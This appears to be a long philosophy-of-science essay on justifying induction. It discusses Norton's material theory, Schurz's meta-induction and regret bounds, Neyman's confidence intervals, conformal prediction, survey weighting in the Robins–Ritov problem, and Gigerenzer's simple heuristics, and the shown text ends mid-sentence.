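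Skeels doubts that this solves Hume's problem. Even if beliefs can support one another in a circle, the links in Norton's network are inductive inferences, and Hume asked what justifies making them. Norton replies that a proposition can itself permit an inference. "If A then B" states something and also permits the step from A to B. In the same way, the fact that samples of elements are generally uniform permits chemists to generalise.

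Norton argues that if the same evidence supported two rival networks, the rivalry would be unstable. When new evidence favours one side even slightly, that side gains facts that warrant further inferences and the other loses them, until one collapses. His examples include the long dispute between dowsers and their critics.

Recent commentators have questioned Norton about the network as a whole. Julien Tricard argued that finite experience can support claims of infinite scope only with the help of a metaphysical principle. In his replies to a 2025 symposium on the book, Norton answered that a provisional hypothesis of infinite scope can take the place of that principle, if the rest of the science later supports it. Agnes Bolinska asked what the large-scale structure of induction is. In a 2026 book forum, Norton could describe it only as "a tangled network" whose parts need checking one by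 one. Raphael Scholl wanted assurance that the circles are harmless, and Norton replied that any unsupported element would be an opportunity for an ambitious scientist. In his view, the long stability of a mature science is strong evidence that no such element remains.

This is a good reason to trust chemistry over its eccentric rivals, but it does not remove the problem of grue. We could construct a second version of all our science in which each general law holds until 2050 and is then replaced by a different one. Its parts seem to support one another as well as the originals do, and it fits all the evidence so far. No observation before 2050 can give either version the small advantage that Norton's argument needs. We can reject the second version because nothing we know about nature makes 2050 special, but that knowledge is part of the first version. The network gives a scientist a reason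 for any particular belief, but it does not help someone who doubts whether the whole network applies to the future.

### Twenty thousand identical results

According to Kelly, traditional philosophers of induction accept that much induction is local but deny that it could be local "all the way down". We trust one newspaper more than another because of what we know about newspapers, but they think this judgment also depends on more general norms. The best test of their view would be a case where we know almost nothing relevant and some conclusion still seems well supported.

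Richard Dawid constructed an apparent counterexample from one of Norton's own examples. A particle rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a certain shape. Newton's laws allow it to stay there forever or to slide off at any moment in any direction, with no cause, and they give no probabilities for these outcomes. In *There are no universal rules for induction*, Norton (2010) had used indeterministic systems without probabilities to argue that the probability calculus is not a universal logic of induction. Dawid asked what would happen if we repeated the experiment. In the version discussed in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021), the particle slides off after 16.8 seconds in each of 20,000 trials. It seems reasonable to expect the same next time, but Newton's laws supply no fact to warrant this.

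Norton's reply depends on whether we still think the theory is complete. If the results make us doubt that it is, a better theory will supply the warrant. If we remain certain that it is, we can infer nothing from the results about the next trial, just as a gambler who is certain that the spins of a roulette wheel are independent can infer nothing from a run of blacks. Peden objects that the gambler knows the chance of black on each spin, whereas the theory of the dome assigns no chances. Still, anyone who saw 20,000 identical results would surely begin to doubt the theory, so the case is a problem for Norton only if the observer remains certain despite those results.

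Peden defends the material theory differently, by counting subsets. In any finite collection of trials that includes these 20,000, some proportion has a 16.8-second wait. Whatever that proportion is, more than 99% of the collection's subsets of 20,000 trials match it to within one percentage point. Without a reason to think that our subset is unusual, we may infer that it is representative, and so that nearly all the trials in the collection turn out the same way. The fact that warrants this inference is about this collection of trials.

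The argument's weak point is the step from what holds for most subsets to what holds for ours. We have seen the first 20,000 trials, not a random selection, so if the particle's behaviour changes later, our sample will be unrepresentative. Peden acknowledges that Norton's theory lacks an account of what defeats such an inference, and he has to assume that "waits 16.8 seconds" is not a description like "grue". He denies offering a universal rule, because some populations are too small and some descriptions unsuitable. But the argument would apply to any large finite collection and any suitable description, which comes close to the kind of general rule Norton rejects.

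### Is "infer as the facts warrant" a universal rule?

One could sum up the material theory as "infer whatever the facts of the domain warrant," which sounds like a rule for every domain. Norton even accepts, as a nearly universal principle of rationality, that if we have good reason to believe some propositions, and they strongly support a conclusion, we have good reason to believe the conclusion.

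But neither statement specifies what to infer. A traveller who obeys the local law everywhere still has to find out what it is in each country. According to *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, nobody can combine the various warranting facts into one system that applies everywhere. The advice is universal, but it is not a general method, because it provides no starting probabilities and no procedure for someone who knows too little about the domain.

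Norton's account also leaves the word "warrant" rather vague. When Kevin Davey asked how facts license inferences, Norton answered that they do so through the meaning of the propositions that express them. That works well for bismuth, where "samples of elements are generally uniform" almost contains the conclusion. It helps less when two facts support different conclusions, or when we need to know how strong the support is.

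Steel (2005) raises a different objection in *The Facts of the Matter*. He argues that the main disputes between theories of induction are about its proper aims and standards, which material facts do not settle. Julian Reiss gave the example of statisticians who agree on all the facts of an experiment but disagree about whether it matters when the experimenter planned to stop collecting data. Norton replied that each side needs further facts to justify its framework, and that if there are none, one or both frameworks may be unwarranted. He did not say which facts could settle this dispute.

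## The case for following the methods with the best record

People who disagree about which facts matter in a domain can still compare how well each side has predicted so far. But trusting a good record is itself an induction, which seems to lead back to Hume's circle. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to avoid the circle by arguing only that induction will succeed if any method does, not that it will succeed.

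### Reichenbach and the clairvoyant

Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, quotes Reichenbach's analogy of a gravely ill man. His physician does not know whether an operation will save him, but knows that no other remedy could. The man has good reason to agree to the operation, even though it may fail.

Reichenbach defended the straight rule, which is to estimate that if m of the first n swans are white, the long-run share of white swans is m/n. If the observed share approaches a limit as observations accumulate, the rule's estimates approach that limit by definition. If the observed share has no limit, there is none for any method to find, so no method can find a limit that the straight rule would miss.

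The argument is valid but proves very little. Someone who ignores the first million swans before adopting the straight rule will also find the limit. And after any finite number of swans, the observed share may still be far from the limit.

The most damaging objection is that people mostly want to predict events, and finding a limit doesn't ensure that they can. In a long series of fair coin tosses, the straight rule finds the limit of one half and still gets half the tosses wrong. It is logically possible that a clairvoyant would get them all right. Schurz (2021), in *Reichenbach’s best alternative account to the problem of induction*, shows that Reichenbach saw the difficulty. He answered that we would count the clairvoyant's successes and, if there were enough, infer by induction that they would continue. Brian Skyrms replied that an inductive reasoner could recognise a good clairvoyant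 without predicting as well as one, and Reichenbach never showed that the reasoner could eventually predict as well.

### The prediction game

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz set out to supply the missing proof. He distinguishes object-induction, which extends patterns in events, from meta-induction, which bases its forecasts on the records of other methods. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) compares them in a game. In each round, every method in a pool forecasts the next event with a number between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist looks at these forecasts and everyone's past scores before making her own forecast. Each player then scores 1 minus their loss for that round.

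The events may follow any sequence, including one chosen by an opponent. The pool may contain weather models, horoscopes or a genuine clairvoyant, as long as the meta-inductivist has access to their forecasts and records. Schurz uses this condition to avoid Putnam's argument, which builds a sequence that defeats a given predictor but that some rival predicts perfectly. The meta-inductivist can use the rival's forecasts if it is in the pool, and she could not have followed it anyway if she has no access to it.

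The obvious strategy is to copy whichever method has the best record so far. This works well once one method takes a lasting lead, but it can fail if the lead keeps changing. Suppose it rains every day and the pool consists of two deceivers, Ann and Bob, who forecast correctly except when somebody is copying them. On the first day they are tied, and the imitator copies Ann, who says it will stay dry. Bob says it will rain and takes the lead. On the second day the imitator copies Bob, who now says it will stay dry, while Ann says it will rain and ties the score. If this pattern continues, Ann and Bob are each right half the time and the imitator is never right.

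Schurz's solution comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. With m methods, after n rounds, the meta-inductivist gives each method the weight

weight = e^(η × total score), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)),

and forecasts the weighted average of all their forecasts. Suppose there are ten methods, and after 100 rounds one has scored 80 points and another 70. The first has about 70 times the weight of the second. If both keep scoring at the same rate for 1,000 rounds, the ratio grows to nearly 800,000. Ann and Bob, however, are never more than a point apart, so their weights become almost equal and the forecast settles near one half. If the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, the meta-inductivist then loses about 0.5 a day, as Ann and Bob do on average.

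Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that exponential weighting generalises conditioning on a mixture of predictors that start with equal weights. The two are the same when the loss is logarithmic and η is fixed at 1. Solomonoff also used such mixtures, but with infinitely many programs and unequal weights.

### What the theorem guarantees

For any sequence of events and any pool of m methods, after n rounds,

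best average score in the pool − average score of the meta-inductivist ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n).

The loss must, like squared loss, lie between 0 and 1 and be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average loss of the separate forecasts.

To see why a bound like this holds, keep η constant and write each weight as e^(−η × total loss), which leads to the same forecasts. The weights start with a sum of m, and the sum can never fall below the weight of the best method alone. When the meta-inductivist suffers a large loss, convexity implies that the methods with most of the weight did badly on average, so the sum shrinks. She therefore can't go on losing heavily unless the best method does too. The calculation gives

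total regret ≤ (ln m) / η + η × n / 8.

If η is small, the first term is large because she is slow to drop bad methods, and if η is large, the second term is large because she overreacts to luck. For a game of known length, the best compromise is η = √(8 ln m / n), which makes the average regret at most 0.71 × √(ln m / n). Schurz's rule lowers η as the game goes on, so she doesn't need to know the length in advance, but the constant in the bound rises from 0.71 to 1.77.

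With ten methods, the average regret is at most about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. A pool of a million methods would raise the second figure only to 0.066, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of methods. For the first seven rounds with ten methods, though, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The total regret can also keep growing, up to about 85 points after 1,000 rounds and 269 after 10,000. (For squared loss, a related rule keeps the total below a fixed multiple of ln m.)

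A method can have small regret and still make terrible forecasts. If ten astrologers all do about as well as a coin toss, the theorem guarantees little more than a coin toss's success rate. Schurz accepts that the meta-inductivist may end up with "the best of a bad lot", and recommends adding meta-induction to a toolbox of competent methods. Meta-induction therefore helps someone who already has candidate methods, but it does not produce any.

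The guarantee also requires that the meta-inductivist can give intermediate forecasts. If she could say only "rain" or "dry", Putnam's construction would make her wrong every day, as it does Solomonoff's mixture, and she would fall far behind either the constant forecast of "rain" or the constant forecast of "dry". For such cases, Schurz proposes a team of meta-inductivists who divide their yes-or-no answers in roughly the proportion given by the weighted average. The guarantee then applies, approximately, to the team's average score.

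New methods may also appear during the game. In a second paper, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg (2019) argued that the case for induction needs a guarantee that covers a growing pool of methods. Schurz has such a guarantee, which holds if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

### From good records to ordinary induction

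The argument so far gives no reason to expect the next loaf to nourish. For that, Schurz needs a second, empirical step. Methods that extend observed patterns have so far predicted better than methods such as prophecy and guesswork, so meta-induction now favours them. This resembles the circular argument that Hume rejected, but Schurz thinks it is not circular because the rule for relying on past success has its own mathematical justification. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, notes that critics have mostly concentrated on the first step, the optimality of meta-induction, and that Schurz's 372-page book on the subject has less than two pages on the second.

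Sterkenburg observes that the method with the most weight need not determine the forecast. Suppose science has 40% of the weight and six rivals have 10% each. If science gives rain a probability of 0.9 and each rival gives it 0.1, the weighted average is 0.42, and the meta-inductivist considers dry weather more likely. The argument therefore needs a much stronger premise, that science's past success has earned it nearly all the weight. Exponential weights make this premise easier to satisfy, since a steady lead of a tenth of a point per round would give science nearly all the weight after 1,000 rounds. But such a lead requires a long series of scored forecasts by both science and its rivals on the same questions, and no such series exists for most of the history of science.

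Sterkenburg concludes that, even with the stronger premise, our reason to follow science holds only for now. A rival might start to predict better tomorrow, and meta-induction would then move towards it. He still considers this an important result, because the practical question is whether to follow science or something else today.

Henderson denies even that much. The argument depends on the premise that if one method is justified, and another gives nearly the same forecast in some situation, then using the second method in that situation is justified too. But a coin toss may happen to agree with a careful scientific prediction, and this does not make tossing coins a sensible way to predict. The justification might carry over if the two methods agreed for a common reason. Here, however, meta-induction succeeds by drawing on successful methods, while object-induction succeeds, when it does,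 because of how the world is. If anything, Henderson says, object-induction should justify meta-induction.

The coin example shows that agreement is not enough to justify a method, but someone deciding whether to eat the bread may not need the method justified. If the meta-inductivist forecasts that the bread will almost certainly nourish, a person could act on that forecast without any opinion of object-induction. The theorem would then have to support that particular forecast, but it limits only the average over many rounds. A completely wrong forecast tomorrow would hardly affect an average over 10,000 days.

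*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) offers a principle to connect a method with belief. People have to act, and when they do, they behave as if they had certain degrees of belief. The principle is that if meta-induction recommends the best available probabilities, it is rational to adopt them as one's own. Schurz responds to the "for now" qualification by arguing that support for any scientific theory is also relative to the present evidence. That seems a fair answer to Sterkenburg, who never claimed that support had to be permanent to be valuable.

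### What counts as induction?

Comparing records also requires knowing which methods are inductive. To avoid defining object-induction, Sterkenburg identifies it with the scientific method as a whole, in competition with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggested using Norton's material theory to pick out good inductive methods in each domain. Bakshi objects that records play no part in Norton's theory. By Norton's standard, Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride was good as soon as the facts about crystals supported it, even though it then had no record of success for a meta-inductivist to consult.

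The records can be in dispute. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, asks whether an approach that admits every kind of prophecy as a candidate might justify something other than induction. Schurz agrees that it could in principle, but says prophecy fails for lack of evidence. He thinks reports of miracles usually depend on hearsay or wishful thinking, and he accepts only observations of a kind that anyone can learn to make by being shown examples. Meta-induction therefore assumes that records of the past are trustworthy, which the regret bound does not establish.

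Tomoji Shogenji sees a deeper tension in Schurz's position. Schurz argues that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable, partly because of "grue" and partly because some priors make learning impossible. One such prior gives every possible sequence of outcomes the same probability, so it forecasts one half whatever has happened. Shogenji worries that these problems also threaten the claim that object-induction has the best record. If we can solve them, he adds, we can defend induction directly and do not need meta-induction.

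A method that predicts exactly as induction does until tonight, and the opposite from tomorrow on, has as good a record as induction. Shogenji suggests that if we admit this method to the pool, we should also admit all the methods that switch on some later date. These make the same prediction as induction about tomorrow, and they outnumber the one that doesn't. Schurz replies that a method may switch more than once. If we count every possible pattern of switches between yes and no, half the methods predict each outcome tomorrow, so neither prediction has a majority.

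Shogenji also proposed treating all the fixed sequences of predictions as a single method that always forecasts one half, which induction easily beats. Schurz answers that whether induction beats it depends on the world. Suppose an inductive rule predicts whichever outcome has been more frequent so far, or 1 if they are tied. On the alternating sequence that defeated Laplace's rule, this rule is wrong every time, so a constant forecast of one half does better.

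Schurz himself replies that his claim about records concerns methods that people have actually used, and nobody has used one that switches tonight. For those who take such methods seriously, he also has a theorem that a meta-inductivist who tracks only a few basic methods can do about as well, in the long run, as any method that switches among them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

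The theorem means that the meta-inductivist doesn't have to track the records of a vast number of strange methods. But it guarantees only the meta-inductivist's average performance and does not show that induction is the right choice tomorrow. It also assumes a choice of basic methods. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could start with methods that project those colours, and would then see our expectation about green emeralds as the one that switches. Bakshi notes that Schurz also appeals to simplicity to exclude such methods, and argues that this amounts to an inductive assumption about the world. If so, meta-induction can justify at most the whole group of methods that share induction's record, and these make different predictions about the next emerald.

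### From the next event to general hypotheses

A forecast for tomorrow also covers much less than a general hypothesis such as "all ravens are black". In *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, Sterkenburg (2021) argued that Schurz's results do not justify assuming that the environment is friendly to induction. Schurz accepts that the limitation to the next event is a challenge, and his 2024 paper extends the game to meet it.

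He wants to justify the hypothesis of exchangeability, under which a forecast depends only on the frequencies of past events, not their order. If it rained on two of three observed days, the probability of rain on another day is the same whichever two they were. Someone who believes this treats the events as having a stable but unknown chance.

Schurz sets three conditions. First, the meta-inductivist's probabilities must be nearly exchangeable in all the games played so far. Second, there must be many such games, with different sequences and forecasts of both the next event and events far ahead. The long-range games can use past events, such as ice ages "predicted" from still earlier data, as long as nobody used the answers to design the methods. Third, the pool must include a basic inductive rule such as the straight rule and, for each outcome, a method that always gives it a high probability.

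These stubborn methods are included to detect change. Suppose the yearly chance of a tornado is 0.1 but will be 0.9 starting fifty years from now. The straight rule predicts well at short range but badly at long range, where the method that always predicts a tornado gains weight. The meta-inductivist then assigns different probabilities to the near and distant future, so exchangeability fails. Schurz argues that if exchangeability survives many such tests, there is no practical way to do as well with probabilities that depend on order, so it is reasonable to believe that order doesn't matter.

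The tests are informative because they can fail, but long-range games have few rounds. Ice ages, for example, recur roughly every 100,000 years. In a game with three methods and eight rounds, one per ice age, the guarantee allows an average regret of up to about 0.66 out of a possible 1.

Schurz also limits the conclusion to periods in which people can test their forecasts. He thinks that biologists who say that all ravens are black mean it for perhaps the next thousand or ten thousand years, since a mutation could change the colour. Chemists who say that salt dissolves in water mean it for all time, but no record of predictions can support this over the claim that salt will dissolve for as long as anyone can check. To reach the stronger claim, Schurz says, chemists have to infer that a physical necessity best explains the regularity. He leaves the defence of such inferences, which some philosophers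 reject altogether, to other work.

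## The case for judging each procedure by its errors

The method with the best record may still be poor, because every method in the pool may be poor. But for many statistical procedures, one can work out or test how often they will lead to errors. The statistician Jerzy Neyman thought this was enough to justify using a procedure, without degrees of belief or any axioms about them. In *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, Neyman (1977) described how investigators find relative frequencies that seem stable in the long run, then guess a chance mechanism that would produce them and check that guess. From that mechanism they can work out how well a rule for acting on observations will perform.

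### What a confidence interval guarantees

Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937. A researcher who wants to know some quantity, such as the average height of a population, collects a sample, calculates a lower and an upper limit by a fixed procedure, and states that the quantity lies between them. With a 95% procedure, 95% of such statements are true in the long run whatever the true value is, so the researcher does not need a prior. Even if a laboratory uses 95% procedures to estimate thousands of unrelated quantities, about 95% of its intervals will contain the right value, provided its assumptions about sampling are correct.

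The 95% describes the procedure, not any one interval. Neyman asked whether there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between the particular limits calculated from a sample. His answer was "obviously in the negative". In his theory, the researcher decides to behave as if the interval contained the true value, and the decision involves no belief.

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) uses an old example to show how much this matters. A ten-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line onto the hatch, which is halfway along the hull. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. Half the time they come from opposite sides of the hatch, so the stretch between them is a 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position.

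Now suppose the bubbles appear at 1 and 1.5 metres on the rescuers' scale. The hatch must be within five metres of both, so it could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6. Only half a metre of that range lies between the bubbles, and when they are this close together, the interval contains the hatch about 5% of the time. If they appear at 0.5 and 9.5 instead, the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5, and the "50%" interval is certain to contain it. Other 50% procedures behave differently:

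| Procedure | Success rate, bubbles 0.5 m apart | Success rate, bubbles 9 m apart | Success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch between the bubbles | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| Midpoint plus or minus 1.46 m | 31% | 100% | 50% |
| Middle half of the possible positions | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In Neyman's theory, the better procedure is the one that less often includes wrong values. By this standard, the best procedure is to take the interval between the bubbles and trim off any impossible positions. This interval also contains the true position only 5% of the time when the bubbles are half a metre apart.

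Ronald Fisher, Neyman's rival, thought one should account for differences in success rate between subsets of samples, such as those with a particular gap between the bubbles. The third procedure succeeds half the time whatever the gap. It also gives the interval a Bayesian would report after starting with all positions equally probable. Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid contradictory probabilities here. One is to follow Neyman and assign no probability to particular intervals, and the other is to condition on the data.

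*Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (Almudevar, 2026) treats the example as a problem in decision theory. The rescuers' main decision is the same under all three procedures, because the intervals share a midpoint and the line should go there. But rescuers who could wait for a third bubble would want to know how uncertain the position is now, and they can't learn that from an overall rate of 50%.

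### A margin that works with any model

The submarine calculation assumes that bubbles are equally likely to form anywhere along the hull. Conformal prediction, a method from machine learning, relies on a weaker kind of assumption. Suppose a company uses a program to predict delivery times. The company takes 99 past deliveries that weren't used to build the program and records how many minutes each prediction was off. It wants ranges that contain the true time for 90% of deliveries, so it uses the 90th smallest error as its margin. If that error is 12 minutes and the program predicts 40 minutes for the next delivery, the range is 28 to 52 minutes.

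This works if the 100 deliveries, the next one and the other 99, are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. The next delivery's error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 100. It falls within the margin when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. For n errors, multiplying n + 1 by the target and rounding up gives the rank, counted from the smallest, of the error to use as the margin.

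The argument doesn't depend on how the program works. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly and the sample is small. A bad program makes larger errors, so the company gets wider ranges, but they still contain the true time 90% of the time. With nine past errors, the margin for a 90% target is the largest of them, and with eight or fewer, no finite margin is enough.

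However, *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes explicit that the guarantee is an average over all the deliveries one might set aside and all the ones that might come next. With 99 errors, the share of future deliveries within the margin typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, depending on which 99 the company set aside. The average can also hide large differences between kinds of delivery. If 80% of deliveries are off-peak and the range is right for 98% of those, it could be right for only 58% of rush-hour deliveries and still meet the 90% target. The company could calculate a separate margin for rush hour, but it would need enough past rush-hour errors. This limitation could be serious in medicine. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to planning radiotherapy,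 where an average over patients may hide poor coverage for an unusual one.

The weak point is the assumption of exchangeability. When it holds, performance on the set-aside cases carries over to future ones, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains, but performance may not carry over if roadworks begin tomorrow. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that the assumption often fails in practice, because conditions drift or cases depend on one another.

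*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits the loss of coverage, using a version of the method that can give some past cases less weight. Swapping a past delivery with the next one may change the distribution of errors, and the loss is at most the weighted sum of these changes over all past deliveries. Roadworks therefore don't reduce coverage if the program predicts as well with them as without them. But the past errors alone don't reveal how large the changes will be. Norton holds that every induction depends on local facts, such as whether tomorrow is like the past 99 deliveries.

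### Surveys that reach some people more easily than others

In a survey, investigators can introduce randomness themselves by choosing by lot whom to observe. They then know the probability of each possible selection, but some Bayesian analyses do not use these probabilities.

Suppose a city has 1,000 people in the north, all of whom cycle to work, and 1,000 in the south, none of whom do. The investigators don't know this. Because the north is cheaper to visit, they sample each northerner with probability 0.9 and each southerner with probability 0.1. They end up with about 900 cyclists and 100 non-cyclists, so the raw mean is 0.9, though the true share of cyclists is 0.5.

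To correct this, they can divide each sampled person's value by that person's probability of being sampled. The 900 cyclists then count as 900/0.9 = 1,000 people and the 100 non-cyclists as 100/0.1 = 1,000, so the estimated share of cyclists is 0.5. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and using it doesn't require knowing why northerners cycle. It works because anyone with value v and sampling probability π contributes v/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so the expected contribution is v.

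A Bayesian has no difficulty with this city either, because the data show that northerners cycle and southerners don't, and the two districts are equally large. The difficulty arises in a larger problem from James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) presents a version that might have 1,000 people, each described by 100,000 characteristics. The sampling probability π is a known but complicated function of all these characteristics, and the probability θ that a person has the value 1 is an unknown function of them. No two people are alike enough to be grouped together like the residents of a district.

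For each person, the probability of the data is

- πθ if the person is in the sample and has the value 1;
- π(1 − θ) if the person is in the sample and has the value 0;
- 1 − π if the person is not in the sample.

Since π is known, the factors π and 1 − π are the same under every hypothesis about θ, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem. The posterior therefore depends on the sampling probabilities only if the prior already connects them with θ.

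Knowing how a sample was chosen often gives a statistician no reason to change beliefs about the quantity being estimated. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) describes an imaginary survey of students' academic interests, with a sampling plan based on everything the university knows about them. A statistician wants to use the survey to estimate how many students are firstborn. Learning the plan would give the statistician no reason to change any beliefs about who is firstborn.

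Robins and Ritov proved that if an estimate does not depend on π, no sample size is large enough to make it accurate for every possible θ and π. Weighting, by contrast, has a guarantee at every sample size. If no sampling probability is below δ, a 95% confidence interval is the weighted estimate plus or minus

√(ln 40 / (2nδ²)).

With δ = 0.1, this is 0.43 for 1,000 people, which is nearly useless, and 0.04 for 100,000. (The typical error is much smaller. In a version of the two-district city with 1,000 people drawn at random, it would be about 0.02.)

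Even a weak connection between π and θ can matter. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, considers a Bayesian who sincerely believes that the two are unrelated. This Bayesian's estimate is close to the raw mean of the sample and, if the belief is true, varies slightly less than the weighted estimate. But suppose that 52% of northerners and 48% of southerners cycle, in a city of 100,000 with half in each district. The raw mean will be about 0.516 instead of 0.5. With some 50,000 people in the sample, chance accounts for an error of only about 0.002, so most of the error comes from a belief that is only slightly wrong.

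One Bayesian reply is to assume that people with similar characteristics have similar values of θ, so that the sample is informative about everyone else. Ritov and colleagues agree that the Bayesian estimate is better than simple weighting if θ varies smoothly enough. But with 100,000 characteristics, θ would have to be extraordinarily smooth, and assuming this could introduce a large bias.

One might also object that π must tell us something about θ, since the survey's designer may have had opinions about who cycles. Robins and Ritov replied that the Bayesian can ask the designer. Under certain conditions, once the Bayesian has taken those opinions into account, learning π itself should not change their beliefs about θ. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) disagrees with Robins and Ritov's conclusion and argues that a committed subjective Bayesian can solve the problem by looking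 at it in the right way.

The most effective reply is to choose a prior that lets θ depend freely on π. The Bayesian then groups people by sampling probability, estimates the share of cyclists in each group, and combines these estimates according to group size, which gives nearly the same answer as weighting. The economist Christopher Sims proposed discarding the original data and modelling only the weighted values. Robins and Wasserman accept that such methods work but call them "frequentist pursuit", since the Bayesian chooses them to imitate an existing estimate. Ritov adds that a prior that lets θ depend freely on π doesn't express the beliefs of someone who thinks the two are at most weakly related.

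That objection is decisive only against those who insist that a prior must represent what a person believed beforehand. Someone quite sure that π and θ are unrelated should use the raw mean, but someone less sure has a reason to allow for a connection. It is hard to settle by introspection how much to allow for one, and Bayesian statisticians working on surveys now also check their methods' error rates. For example, *Coherent and robust Bayesian inference under informative sampling via sample-level weight models* (2026) criticizes an earlier Bayesian method because its intervals contain the true value less often than they should, even though its estimates converge on that value.

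Weighting has problems too. The statistician Debabrata Basu imagined a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The owner's statistician selects Sambo, an average elephant, with probability 99/100, and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. If Sambo is selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is just over Sambo's weight. If the huge Jumbo is selected, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Averaged over all possible selections, these absurd estimates give the right total. Datta and Polson (2026) discuss this case and the Robins–Ritov problem together as "weak paradoxes" in *Inverse Probability Weighting*.

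A common modification, which Ritov also uses, divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. For the circus, it gives 50 times the weight of whichever elephant was weighed, which is much more sensible than the original estimate, which is right on average but unusable. When sampling probabilities differ widely, though, even improved versions can be erratic, and Robins, Sued and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that it may then be better to fill in the missing values with a model.

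### Rules that ignore information

When nobody knows the relevant probabilities, researchers can still test a procedure on cases that were not used to fit it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have used such tests to argue that very simple rules, or heuristics, often predict better than methods that use all the information.

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced a heuristic called take-the-best. Suppose we want to know which of two cities has more people, and we have a list of yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A clue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right, among the pairs where the two cities differ on that clue. We start with the most valid clue. Suppose that is the football clue. If only one city has a top-league team, we choose that city and ignore the other clues. If both have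 a team or neither does, we go on to the next most valid clue.

The main test covered 20 sets of data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The researchers compared take-the-best with tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each option, and with multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each clue. They fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best and tallying were both more accurate on average on the second half. Take-the-best looked at an average of 2.4 clues, while the other two used 7.7. Gigerenzer's group had asked audiences of decision theorists to predict the result, and they usually guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

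Nick Chater and colleagues then compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city problem. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with larger samples. Brighton noticed that they had included the training cities in the test, which favours methods that memorise their data. In a new analysis that kept training and test cities separate, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

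Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to find the portfolio with the least risk for a given expected return. To use his method with 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. A simpler alternative is to put 1/25 of the money into each asset. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 versions of the optimal method on seven sets of data, using returns from outside the periods used to fit them. None was consistently better than equal shares on return relative to risk, the risk-free return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required. Errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from optimising.

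Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal weighting is still hard to beat. But other researchers have proposed rules that they say do better, and Li warns that comparisons based on a few datasets may reflect which ones the researchers happened to choose.

### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

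error = bias² + variance + noise.

When we apply a method to many samples from the same source, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Apart from noise, a method's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. For example, if a rigid method has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9, their errors are 5 and 9, so the rigid method predicts better. With ten times as much data, the variances would typically fall to about 0.1 and 0.9. The errors would then be about 4.1 and 0.9, and the flexible method would predict much better.

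Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with temperature curves fitted to samples of 30 days. In an invented climate whose true pattern was a cubic curve, a quadratic predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial. The degree-10 polynomial could match the true pattern, which the quadratic could not, but it also fitted the random variation in each sample.

Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the clues are related to one another. In the city problem, when the researchers recalculated each clue's validity to allow for the clues before it, accuracy fell to about the level of the complex methods. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated clues, this refined version did better, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Take-the-best did better in another environment, where the clues were closely related to the answer and to one another. Anyone who chooses it for a new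 problem therefore assumes something about the environment.

Gigerenzer concludes that the mind does better with a toolbox of specialised rules than with one general-purpose method. Gigerenzer (2008) gives equal status to logic, probability and heuristics, and denies that any of them is always best.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love accept that heuristics can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is the reason. They start with a regression in which the direction of each clue is known. For example, a higher league position never makes a team less likely to win. The prior for each clue's weight is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with width η.

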